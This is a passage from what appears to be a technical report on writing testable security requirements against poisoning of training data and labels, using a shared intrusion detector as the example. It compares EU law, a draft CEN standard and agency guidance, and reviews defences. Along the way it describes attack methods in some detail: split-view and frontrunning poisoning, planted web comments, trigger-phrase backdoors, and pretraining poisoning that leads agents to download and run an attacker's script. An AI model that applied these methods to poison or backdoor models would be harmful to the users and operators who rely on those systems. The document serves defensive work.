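| Resolve | Staff remove the batch and retrain | Staff restore the weights from before the attack | Staff close the route the attacker used |
| Control | The firewall may block only a limited number of addresses an hour | No participant counts for more than a third of the average | Participants delete records after 90 days, so less can leak |

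The scheme works better for poisoning than for confidentiality. Staff can usually repair a poisoned detector by restoring clean data and older weights, if they kept them, but no one can make traffic records secret again once an attacker has reconstructed them.

The draft's definition of model poisoning is broader than the Act's. It includes deliberate manipulation of model parameters and training processes as well as pre-trained components, so it easily covers the electricity company's update of −5.25. It is still unclear whether the draft covers insiders, because its introduction describes the aim as resilience against "unauthorized third parties", and its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems refers to "malicious third parties".

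It is also unclear whether the draft's definition of a confidentiality attack covers an aggregator that rebuilds the hospital's records from its updates. The definition includes extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information, for instance about training data, and the aggregator does this. But a note adds that these attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which sounds more like an outsider querying a finished model. An update is a message sent during training, so it counts only if "interfaces" is read broadly.

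The draft takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from draft ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI. Under that definition, an attacker manipulates the data used to train the model and so affects how the system behaves. Flipping a label should count, since labels are training data. The draft's list of defined terms has entries for "fine-tuning data" and "model weights", but not for "label" or "federated learning".

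### Tests, assets and the limits of the draft

prEN 18282 comes closest, among the texts compared here, to providing for tests of the model itself. It has clauses on poisoning-resistance testing, confidentiality testing, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. Another clause covers the points in a system's life that trigger testing, which matters for a detector whose operators keep retraining it.

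The section on testing with disguised inputs has four subheadings, including one on how much the attacker knows, while the section on poisoning-resistance testing has none and takes up less than a page. A poisoning test also needs assumptions about the attacker, because "resistant to poisoning" has no definite meaning until the tester states which attack was used. The three organisations hold a million records between them. Flipping 10,000 labels at random may barely change the detector, flipping 200,000 may ruin it, and flipping 500 carefully chosen ones may make it miss one particular attack.

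Annex D lists the AI-specific assets and is "normative", meaning that a provider must follow it to claim conformity. The annexes with example measures and recommended organisational controls are "informative", meaning that they are advice. The AI protection profile presented in Rome takes its assets from this draft, so Annex D may determine which assets laboratories try to break. Vendors of joint training software will want to know whether it includes labels and model updates.

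The draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and says that nobody can eliminate every risk. This is reasonable, and the Common Criteria offer no such guarantee either. Another principle creates more difficulty for testers, because it lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The tester may then have to judge a written argument instead of trying an attack. How well this fits with the draft's promise of "objective criteria" will depend on how often providers use the exception.

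The draft, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and others comment, on 7 May 2026. In Germany the comment period closed on 15 July. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Even after publication, products that conform to the standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Until then, following it is a sensible way to prepare.

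To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, an expert who objected in June that it neglects federated learning might see no change until the second edition. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, has since asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

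### What the security agencies recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most practical advice on stored data, but it is not binding. The US National Security Agency issued it jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, especially government bodies, defence suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure.

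Its advice on files is specific enough to test. Whoever supplies the data signs the original version, and anyone who changes it signs the revision. The organisation keeps the data in a signed, append-only database, so a resized or otherwise altered item becomes a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The training system checks the database's certificate at the start of each run. If the check fails, the organisation aborts training and audits the whole database. A tester could corrupt a copy of the hospital's database and see whether training starts, much as in the drafted requirement for stored data.

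The agencies justify their call for hashes with the example of datasets that consist of lists of web links. The owner of a linked site may let its domain expire, and an attacker can then buy the domain and replace the content. According to the guidance, buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curator recorded a hash of the content when compiling the list, anyone who downloads the content later can use it to detect the change. The hospital would face the same risk if its labelling program fetched lists of known attack patterns from outside sites.

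The advice is much looser on whether the data is harmless to train on. Buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certification that a dataset is free from *known* compromised data. The traffic from the summer of harmless requests would qualify for this certification, because nobody knew about the attack. The agencies describe filtering malicious data for large general-purpose models as "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods.

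Some of the recommendations suit an intrusion detector badly. One is to remove statistically unusual records before training, but in network traffic these include many of the attacks the detector has to learn. Another is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples. That may help against a few bad records, but it does nothing about a participant who sends a bad update, because the electricity company brought the shared weight down to zero with only a tenth of the data.

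The guidance also offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift, the ordinary change in data over time. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This probably holds for clumsy attackers. But the summer of harmless requests could look like drift, and retraining on recent data, the recommended remedy for drift, is what that attacker wants.

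The guidance mentions federated learning only as a way to protect privacy. The agencies recommend combining it with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. They do not discuss participants who send bad updates. They also advise that the output of an AI system should normally have the same classification as its input. If the three organisations applied that rule to training, they would have to guard each update as closely as the traffic records used to compute it.

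### A standard for the strongest attackers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an AI company would need to withstand attacks by the best-equipped states, meaning operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, dated March, and no one has to follow it. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

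The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Like the Common Criteria catalogue, SP 800-53 has standard sentences with blanks, but its controls apply to an organisation and its systems rather than to a single product. An overlay fills in the blanks for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organisation to examine incoming information for "unsanctioned" content and block any it finds. The overlay fills in the blank with poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to get round a model's safeguards) and adversarial examples.

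All data from outside enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it, and people review all or a sample of what the tools quarantine. Only data that passes may leave the staging area. The organisation records which version of the screening tool checked each dataset so it can screen the data again when the tools improve.

An evaluator could test the first part well by trying to move an unscreened file past the staging area. But the screening depends on detecting adversarial content. Thiergart and colleagues call doing this robustly an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A product could therefore meet every rule about where data may travel and still accept poisoned data. The problem is worse for an intrusion detector, because nearly all of its training data comes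 from traffic that outsiders helped to create.

The draft is clearer than the AI Act about insiders. It names them as a threat and requires two people to authorise sensitive operations. It contains no rule about training labels, but applying the same idea to them would stop one analyst at the hospital from relabelling a batch alone.

The draft mentions gradients once, in an aside about training across several sites. Under the draft, the most valuable model weights stay in isolated enclaves, each in a single building, with no network connection between them. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, and the draft suggests, as a speculative example, synchronising gradients this way once a day. At that pace, 40 rounds of federated averaging would take the three organisations at least 40 days. The encryption would prevent a thief from reading an update in transit,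 but it would not prevent a participant from sending a malicious one.

### Which texts mention labels and updates

| Text | Labels | Shared updates | Binding | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Names labelling as part of data preparation | Not mentioned | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Records of the labelling process and a sample of labels, without a pass mark |
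| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not named, though a flipped label fits "data poisoning" | Not mentioned | Yes, from the same dates | Little, without a standard |
| prEN 18282 | No definition of its own | No definition of its own, but "model poisoning" is broad enough | No; could later support a presumption of conformity | Poisoning resistance and confidentiality, under clauses with acceptance criteria |
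| NSA guidance | In passing | Federated learning as a privacy technique only | No | Hashes, signatures and whether training stops after a failed check |
| SL5 draft | No rule on training labels | One aside on transporting gradients | No | Whether unscreened data can leave the staging area |

The only text that clearly makes labelling a legal duty treats it as a matter of quality. Judging by their public wording, none of the five has an explicit rule about what an aggregator should do with a suspicious update. Most of them were probably written with a single organisation in mind, one that collects data, trains a model and answers for the result. In that arrangement, labels look like part of the dataset and updates stay inside the organisation.

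### Requirements on a product and on an organisation

The texts also differ in what they cover. The Common Criteria apply to a product, and prEN 18282 applies mainly to an AI system, though it allows organisational measures. The NSA guidance and the SL5 draft cover what organisations should do, as does EN 18286, a related CEN-CENELEC standard on how a provider should run its quality management. The approval vote on EN 18286 closed in June 2026, while prEN 18282 was still at the enquiry stage.

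The hospital needs both product and organisational requirements for labels. The drafted rule that the training software must reject any label without a valid signature is a product requirement, which a laboratory can test in an afternoon with repeatable results. An organisational requirement could be that analysts never share their signing keys, which the software cannot detect, and that two analysts review each doubtful case. An auditor has to check this through records, interviews and spot visits, and the findings may change when staff are away.

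Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Providers also depend on evidence that others hold. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into a checklist of questions for developers of hiring software. They found that the Act sets detailed obligations but gives limited guidance on how to put them into practice. They also note that when a developer builds on another company's model, the developer is responsible for the finished system, but the other company has much of the technical information needed to show that the system complies.

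Federated learning widens that gap, because organisations use it to avoid sharing their data. A provider of the shared detector would be responsible for traffic records held by three organisations and labels made by a fourth, but could not inspect the records without defeating the purpose of the arrangement. Before the first training round, the provider could specify in the contract which hashes, signatures and labelling records each party must hand over.

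## Integrity of training data

Integrity of training data can mean that nobody has altered the data since a given moment, that it comes from the stated source, or that it is harmless to train on. Hashes and signatures can cover the first two, and a laboratory can test both with ordinary tools. The third matters most to the hospital and is the hardest to turn into a requirement.

### Hashes, signatures and access control

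A requirement that data be "unaltered" has to specify when the hospital takes the hash. If the hospital takes it at the end of the month, the hash cannot be used to detect changes made earlier, while the records sat in a shared folder. The hospital also needs access control that lets only the collecting program write to that folder. A signature on the hash then ties the closed dataset to the hospital.

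Someone also has to check the hash. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined two collections of face images whose maintainers publish hashes. For each collection, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them. Both collections would have met a requirement that the supplier "provide hashes", but a requirement that training must not start after a failed check would have exposed the lack of verification.

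### When the data changes after review

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. These datasets are vulnerable to the expired-domain attack that the NSA guidance describes. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and a later user see different images at the same address. In 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

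To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, though they served only error pages. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the target image in the way they had chosen in 60% of trials. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

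Checking each image against a stored hash stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the original files. Strict checking would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, many of which had perhaps only been resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

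Hashes do not protect against the second attack in the same work, which the researchers call frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, and many language datasets include them. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then. Editors would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the vandalism. Its hash would still match, because the snapshot would be exactly what Wikipedia published. The researchers estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did nothing to stop the edits.

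The remedy is to delay training on new data. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes and applied the corrections trusted editors made in that time, it would catch 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. The three organisations could likewise hold traffic records for two weeks before training, so that incident reports have time to arrive. An evaluator can test this by submitting a record, reporting it as malicious a week later and checking that it never reaches the training set. The delay would not help against the attacker who sends harmless requests all summer, because nobody would report those requests.

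### When strangers can write to the source

Many websites let visitors post comments, and programs that collect text for language models copy the comments along with the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. When they simulated planting comments there, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. The overall chance is

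0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The true success rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that the researchers could not see. The researchers also used only one set of filters, and a company with different filters could get a different result.

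Signatures would not catch these comments, since the site's owner did publish the page. Outsiders can also cause entries in the hospital's traffic logs. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without logging in. The hospital could mark every record that an outsider could have caused and limit how many of them enter training. That requirement is easy to test because it depends on where a record came from, not on whether it is harmful.

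### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally train on more text. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as many tokens per weight.

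The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to produce a model that writes normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produces gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers trained an existing model to obey harmful requests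 that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against concluding that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

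In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. They stated, for example, that file paths containing the word "anthropic" require a certain command, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker.

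The researchers gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every request. The largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle agent and 13.1% for the smallest. On a separate set of ordinary tasks the agents never ran it, and their general abilities matched those of clean models. All three agents would have passed a check like the drafted FDP_TRN_EXT.1, which runs the new model on a sealed test set, unless the set happened to contain the trigger.

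Here, though, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for the same trigger with about 500,000 documents. They trained only one model with the smaller number, so the 1.4% is uncertain.

Graf and colleagues found a much weaker lasting effect. They poisoned models with comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. Larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in the agent experiments they kept more of it. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations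 can overwrite a general preference, while clean training may never affect a rule about one kind of file path. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training, so no single figure is safe for all models.

### What a percentage limit allows

Suppose a requirement limits poisoned data to 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-weight model, this allows 260 million poisoned tokens, more than 600 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Doubling the dataset doubles the amount of poison allowed, although the attacker needs no more than before. A limit on the number of poisoned records does not grow with the dataset.

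None of these experiments used network traffic as training data, so the constant number may not carry over to the shared detector. It plausibly holds for backdoors, because clean records rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. It is less plausible for an attack meant to change how the detector classifies common traffic, because every additional clean record counteracts the poison.

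Spot checks are also likely to miss a small number of poisoned records. If 250 of the organisations' million records are poisoned and an inspector examines 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned record is about 22%. If the same 250 are among ten million records, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The inspector would also have to recognise the record as poisoned.

### Screening for poison

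Software can examine every record and remove suspicious ones. Two numbers describe how well this works: recall, the share of poisoned records that the software catches, and the false positive rate, the share of clean records that it removes by mistake.

Even a very good filter would flag many clean records. Suppose it had 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and 250 of the organisations' million records were poisoned. It would catch 245 and miss 5. It would also flag about 50,000 clean records, so fewer than one in 200 flagged records would be poisoned. Analysts could not review them all by hand, and automatic deletion would risk losing records of rare attacks.

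Recent tests of real filters went much worse for the defenders:

- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of the filters found none of the poison, and the best found about 40%.
- *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers the filters that developers use to clean web text. One of them, a widely used quality classifier, would keep 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a collection meant to damage models that train on it. It would keep only 11.2% of real English web pages, so it preferred the poison to the ordinary web.
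- *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive filtering even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies poisoned malware detectors, the closest case to the shared detector. The poisoned files are valid programs that resemble normal training samples. The attack still usually worked after defenders removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

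Filters are also hard to rely on because an attacker can adapt. *TraceGuard* (2026) explains that filters depend on a measurable difference between poisoned and clean samples, which the attacker can often reduce without weakening the attack. It proposes building filters on properties that are harder to hide. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, report that poisoning aimed at one particular input leaves no trace in the dataset's overall statistics, and that some inputs are much easier to target than others. An attack's average success rate can therefore be low even when the one input the attacker cares about is easy to target.

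The hospital can still write a testable requirement for screening. For example, it could require the filter to catch at least 95% of the poisoned records from five named attacks while removing at most 6% of clean records. A second laboratory could repeat the test, but a pass would not show that the filter works against other attacks. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter needs near-perfect recall when a few documents are enough to poison a model.

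### Replacing "harmless" with a bound

Another kind of requirement limits how much a small number of records can influence predictions, whatever the records contain, so there is no need to recognise poisoned ones. An example is "No prediction changes if someone adds or removes up to k training records." The hospital can choose k, and some training methods have been mathematically proven to meet this requirement.

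*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced such a method. It splits the training data into groups, trains a separate sub-model on each group and lets the sub-models vote. A hash of each record's content determines its group, so every record belongs to exactly one. If the three organisations use 51 groups and an attacker adds or removes a record, only one group changes, so at most one of the 51 votes changes.

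Now suppose that a connection arrives and the sub-models vote 36 to 15 that it is an attack. The attacker wants the verdict "benign". Each record added or removed can move at most one vote from "attack" to "benign", which narrows the gap by two. After ten such changes the vote is at worst 26 to 25, and the detector still says "attack". An eleventh could make it 25 to 26. The verdict therefore tolerates 10 insertions or deletions. In general,

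tolerance = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here (36 − 15) / 2 = 10.5, which gives 10. When a tie is possible, the full formula first subtracts one more vote if the tie-breaking rule would favour the runner-up.

Changing an existing record counts as two steps, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. The new version has a different hash and may land in a different group, so two votes can change. The same verdict therefore tolerates only five changed records. (If an attacker can flip labels but not alter the records, a variant of the method assigns groups without looking at the label, and each flip then counts once.)

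The proof does not depend on what the added records contain, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger would not fool a detector trained on clean data.

### Testing the bound

The proof holds only if each sub-model depends solely on its own group. Ordinary training software can break this condition in subtle ways. If it assigned records to groups by their position in the file, one new record at the top would shift all the others. Random choices during training would also make the sub-models differ from run to run, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seed. They also corrected published code that calculated the image-scaling constants from the whole training set. The shared detector would have the same fault if it divided every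 count of failed logins by the largest count in the dataset, because one extreme record could then affect all 51 sub-models.

An extended component in the style of the Common Criteria, again with an invented code, could read:

> FDP_PTB_EXT.1.1: The TSF shall train each sub-model using only *the records assigned to its group*.
>
> FDP_PTB_EXT.1.2: The TSF shall report with each verdict *the number of training records that can be added or removed without changing the verdict*.

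An evaluator can test the first part without knowing anything about poisoning, by training the detector, adding one record, training it again and comparing hashes of the sub-models' weights. At least 50 of the 51 hashes must match after a record is added, and at least 49 after an existing record is changed. For the second part, the evaluator recalculates the tolerance from the votes.

The bound applies only to training records. A dishonest participant in the federated training could send bad updates for all 51 sub-models at once, and the proof would no longer guarantee the verdict.

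### The cost of splitting the data

With more groups, each sub-model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi for three image collections. "Tolerance" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer. Training time is the total for all sub-models on one graphics processor, though they can also train in parallel.

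| Training images | Sub-models | Accuracy without an attack | Tolerance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
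| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the method works well on them. For photographs, going from 50 to 250 sub-models lowers both the accuracy and the tolerance, because weak sub-models make different predictions and the votes are close. The method also requires more computation in use, since the shared detector would have to evaluate every connection 51 times.

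An intrusion detector might do worse than the table suggests. Splitting a million records into 51 groups gives each sub-model about 19,600, which may be plenty for common traffic. But if the dataset contains only 40 examples of a rare attack, about 23 sub-models would get none and about 18 would get only one, so the majority might well vote "benign".

The tolerance can also never exceed half the number of sub-models. To tolerate 5,000 requests from the summer attacker, for example, the organisations would need at least 10,000 sub-models with about 100 records each. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tests partition-and-vote with only five sub-models, which can guarantee a verdict against at most two added records. The method usually failed to stop the attack in that test. This does not contradict the proof, but it shows how little protection a buyer might get from a product that advertises the method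 without stating the number of sub-models.

The bound is more useful where access control already keeps the attacker's share small. Suppose the analysts keep a closed collection of confirmed attacks, and every addition needs two people's approval. Someone who steals an account might add a handful of records before anyone notices, and a tolerance of 10 records would cover that. Anyone on the internet can add thousands of records to open logs, so the organisations would first have to cap what outsiders can add.

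Later methods improve on the original partition-and-vote defense, but the room for improvement may be limited. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a way to reuse each record in several sub-models, which raises the number of poisoned records the defense can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible result, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mainly from learners that need less data.

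### Bounds on the weights

Some newer methods train a single model and calculate every value its weights could have reached if an attacker had altered the data within set limits. If the model would give the same answer for an input with any of those weights, the answer is certified.

The one-weight detector from earlier shows how this works and why it is difficult. It starts at w = 0.5 and trains on a record with x = 1 and y = 1, using a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose an attacker can shift x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The gradient is 2x(0.5x − 1), which stays between −1 and −0.99 over that range, so the new weight lies between 0.599 and 0.600.

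A simpler calculation bounds the two factors separately, with 2x between 1.8 and 2.2 and 0.5x − 1 between −0.55 and −0.45. Multiplying the extremes gives a gradient between −1.21 and −0.81, and a new weight between 0.581 and 0.621. This range is safe to use but 40 times too wide, because it includes impossible cases where x is 0.9 in one factor and 1.1 in the other. The excess builds up at each training step until the range may be too wide to certify anything.

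*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids most of this excess by solving an exact optimisation problem for each training step. On a simple artificial dataset with the largest alterations tested, it gave correct, certified answers for 81.4% of test points, compared with 71.5% and 69.0% for two earlier methods. With smaller alterations, the three performed about equally. The method can also express realistic limits, such as "any missing answer in this survey could have been any valid answer". On a health survey with 714 responses, 98.6% of predictions stayed the same however the missing mental-health answers were filled in, but only 56.3% of the certified predictions were correct.

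The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires solving two optimisation problems for every weight at every step, and the number of cases the solver has to explore can grow very quickly. In one comparison, the solver explored 36 cases in the first two steps with 10 records per step, and 174,552 with 100 records per step. The experiments used small networks and datasets, far below the scale of a detector trained on a million records. The main guarantees also cover a different attacker, who can alter existing records slightly but cannot add new ones. The hospital would have to check which attacker a certificate covers before comparing its number with the tolerance from a vote.

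### Whether a certified bound amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about attackers who disguise inputs to a trained model, but much of the argument also applies to poisoning. A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Their example is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so all of its answers can be certified.

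A detector whose 51 sub-models always vote "benign" would also tolerate 25 added or removed records on every connection, yet it would never catch an attack. The summer of harmless requests could have a similar effect. If thousands of those requests were spread across all the groups, every sub-model might learn to classify the unusual rhythm as safe. The detector would then let the autumn attack through by 51 votes to 0, with the maximum tolerance of 25 records.

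Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. Anyone who could see the tolerance of each verdict would know which verdicts could be changed with the fewest poisoned records, so the detector should report it only to trusted staff. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections. They accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but think that a false sense of safety is likely to outweigh the benefit.

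That last judgement depends on how people use the certificate, which Cullen and colleagues do not measure. Their main argument is convincing against a product advertised by its tolerance alone, but weaker against a requirement that also counts correct answers, as Levine and Feizi's "certified accuracy" does. The hospital could require the detector to correctly identify at least 90% of the attacks in a sealed test set, each with a tolerance of 10 or more. The detector that always votes "benign" would score zero. The test set still has to contain the right attacks, and the tolerance of 10 still has to reflect what an attacker could really add.

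## Integrity of labels

The sealed test set is labelled too, so if someone has marked its attacks as "benign", a detector that misses those attacks will pass the test.

Labels need a separate requirement because they are judgements made after the sensor has recorded the connection. The hash of the traffic file stays the same whether a label is right or wrong.

A record's correct label can also change even when the record stays the same. An analyst may mark a connection "benign" in March and learn in June that it was the first step of a break-in. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of files for testing malware detectors, labels its files with antivirus verdicts collected after a wait of at least 90 days. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 19% of the labels in an older malware collection differed when the files were scanned again. The hospital should therefore freeze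 its traffic records when it closes the dataset, but keep a controlled way to correct the labels.

### Flipped labels, honest errors and clean labels

Random label errors are unintentional and scattered through the data, as when an analyst clicks the wrong button. In label flipping, an attacker chooses which labels to change. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct and the attacker manipulates the examples. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that slightly alters an image of a handwritten 1 so that the model classifies it as a 7. People still see a 1, so the label is correct.

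| Check | Random error | Label flipping | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the label and its record | Misses it | Catches changes made after signing, but not a lie by the signer | Misses it |
| Second analyst labels the same record independently | Catches most | Catches most, unless the two collude | Misses it, because both give the correct label |
| Trusted analyst re-labels a random sample | Measures how common it is | Catches it if flips are common | Misses it |
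| Limit on records that outsiders can cause | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

Accidental errors can also be systematic. If the list of known attack patterns has a faulty entry, the labelling program will mislabel every connection that matches it.

### Rules, scanners and analysts

The makers of CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic with simulated attacks, labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during a certain period. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw traffic and found that many of these connections contained no attack. In two categories of web attack, most connections carried no data from the attacker. They reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset, though some of this work corrected how a program had split the traffic into connections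 rather than wrong labels.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, attributes mislabelling in other popular datasets to the same kind of rule. Researchers still use CICIDS2017, but *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version and also removes connections with conflicting labels. The three organisations could each check their own data for such conflicts with little effort.

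Malware labels often come from votes by antivirus engines. VirusTotal runs each file through dozens of engines and returns all their verdicts, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide how many engines must call a file malicious before it is labelled as malware. *MH-1M* (2025) reports a comparison of thresholds from one to eight and recommends four. In *LAMDA* (2025), another malware collection, raising the threshold from four to ten cut the number of samples labelled as malware by 58%. Anyone who can edit the threshold can therefore relabel more than half of the malware in that dataset without changing any files, so the threshold needs the same protection as the labels.

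Bai and colleagues tested such votes against published reports by security experts. They collected 8,172 malicious Android apps and compared the families (groups of related malware) assigned by experts with those assigned by software. Two labelling tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25% of the apps that both had assigned to a family. Both tools combine VirusTotal verdicts, so they can inherit the same mistakes. Naming a family is harder than deciding whether a file is malicious, so the error rate for an "attack" or "benign" label may be much lower.

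The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their number. Bai and colleagues trained a classifier on labels with as many errors as those of one antivirus vendor, which disagreed with the experts on about 55% of apps. The classifier was still right 81% of the time when the wrong families were chosen at random, but only 54% of the time when the errors followed the vendor's typical confusions. A limit on the error rate alone would not distinguish between the two datasets.

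Experts also disagree about labels. A Kaspersky report assigned one app to a family called Youzicheng, while an IBM report assigned it to Cookiethief. Bai and colleagues could not tell which was right, so they excluded the app, along with three others for the same reason. These four cases include only conflicts in published reports, so they do not give an error rate for analysts.

### Labels that record a preference

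Developers of language models also use labels that record what people prefer. Annotators compare two answers or rate one, a reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

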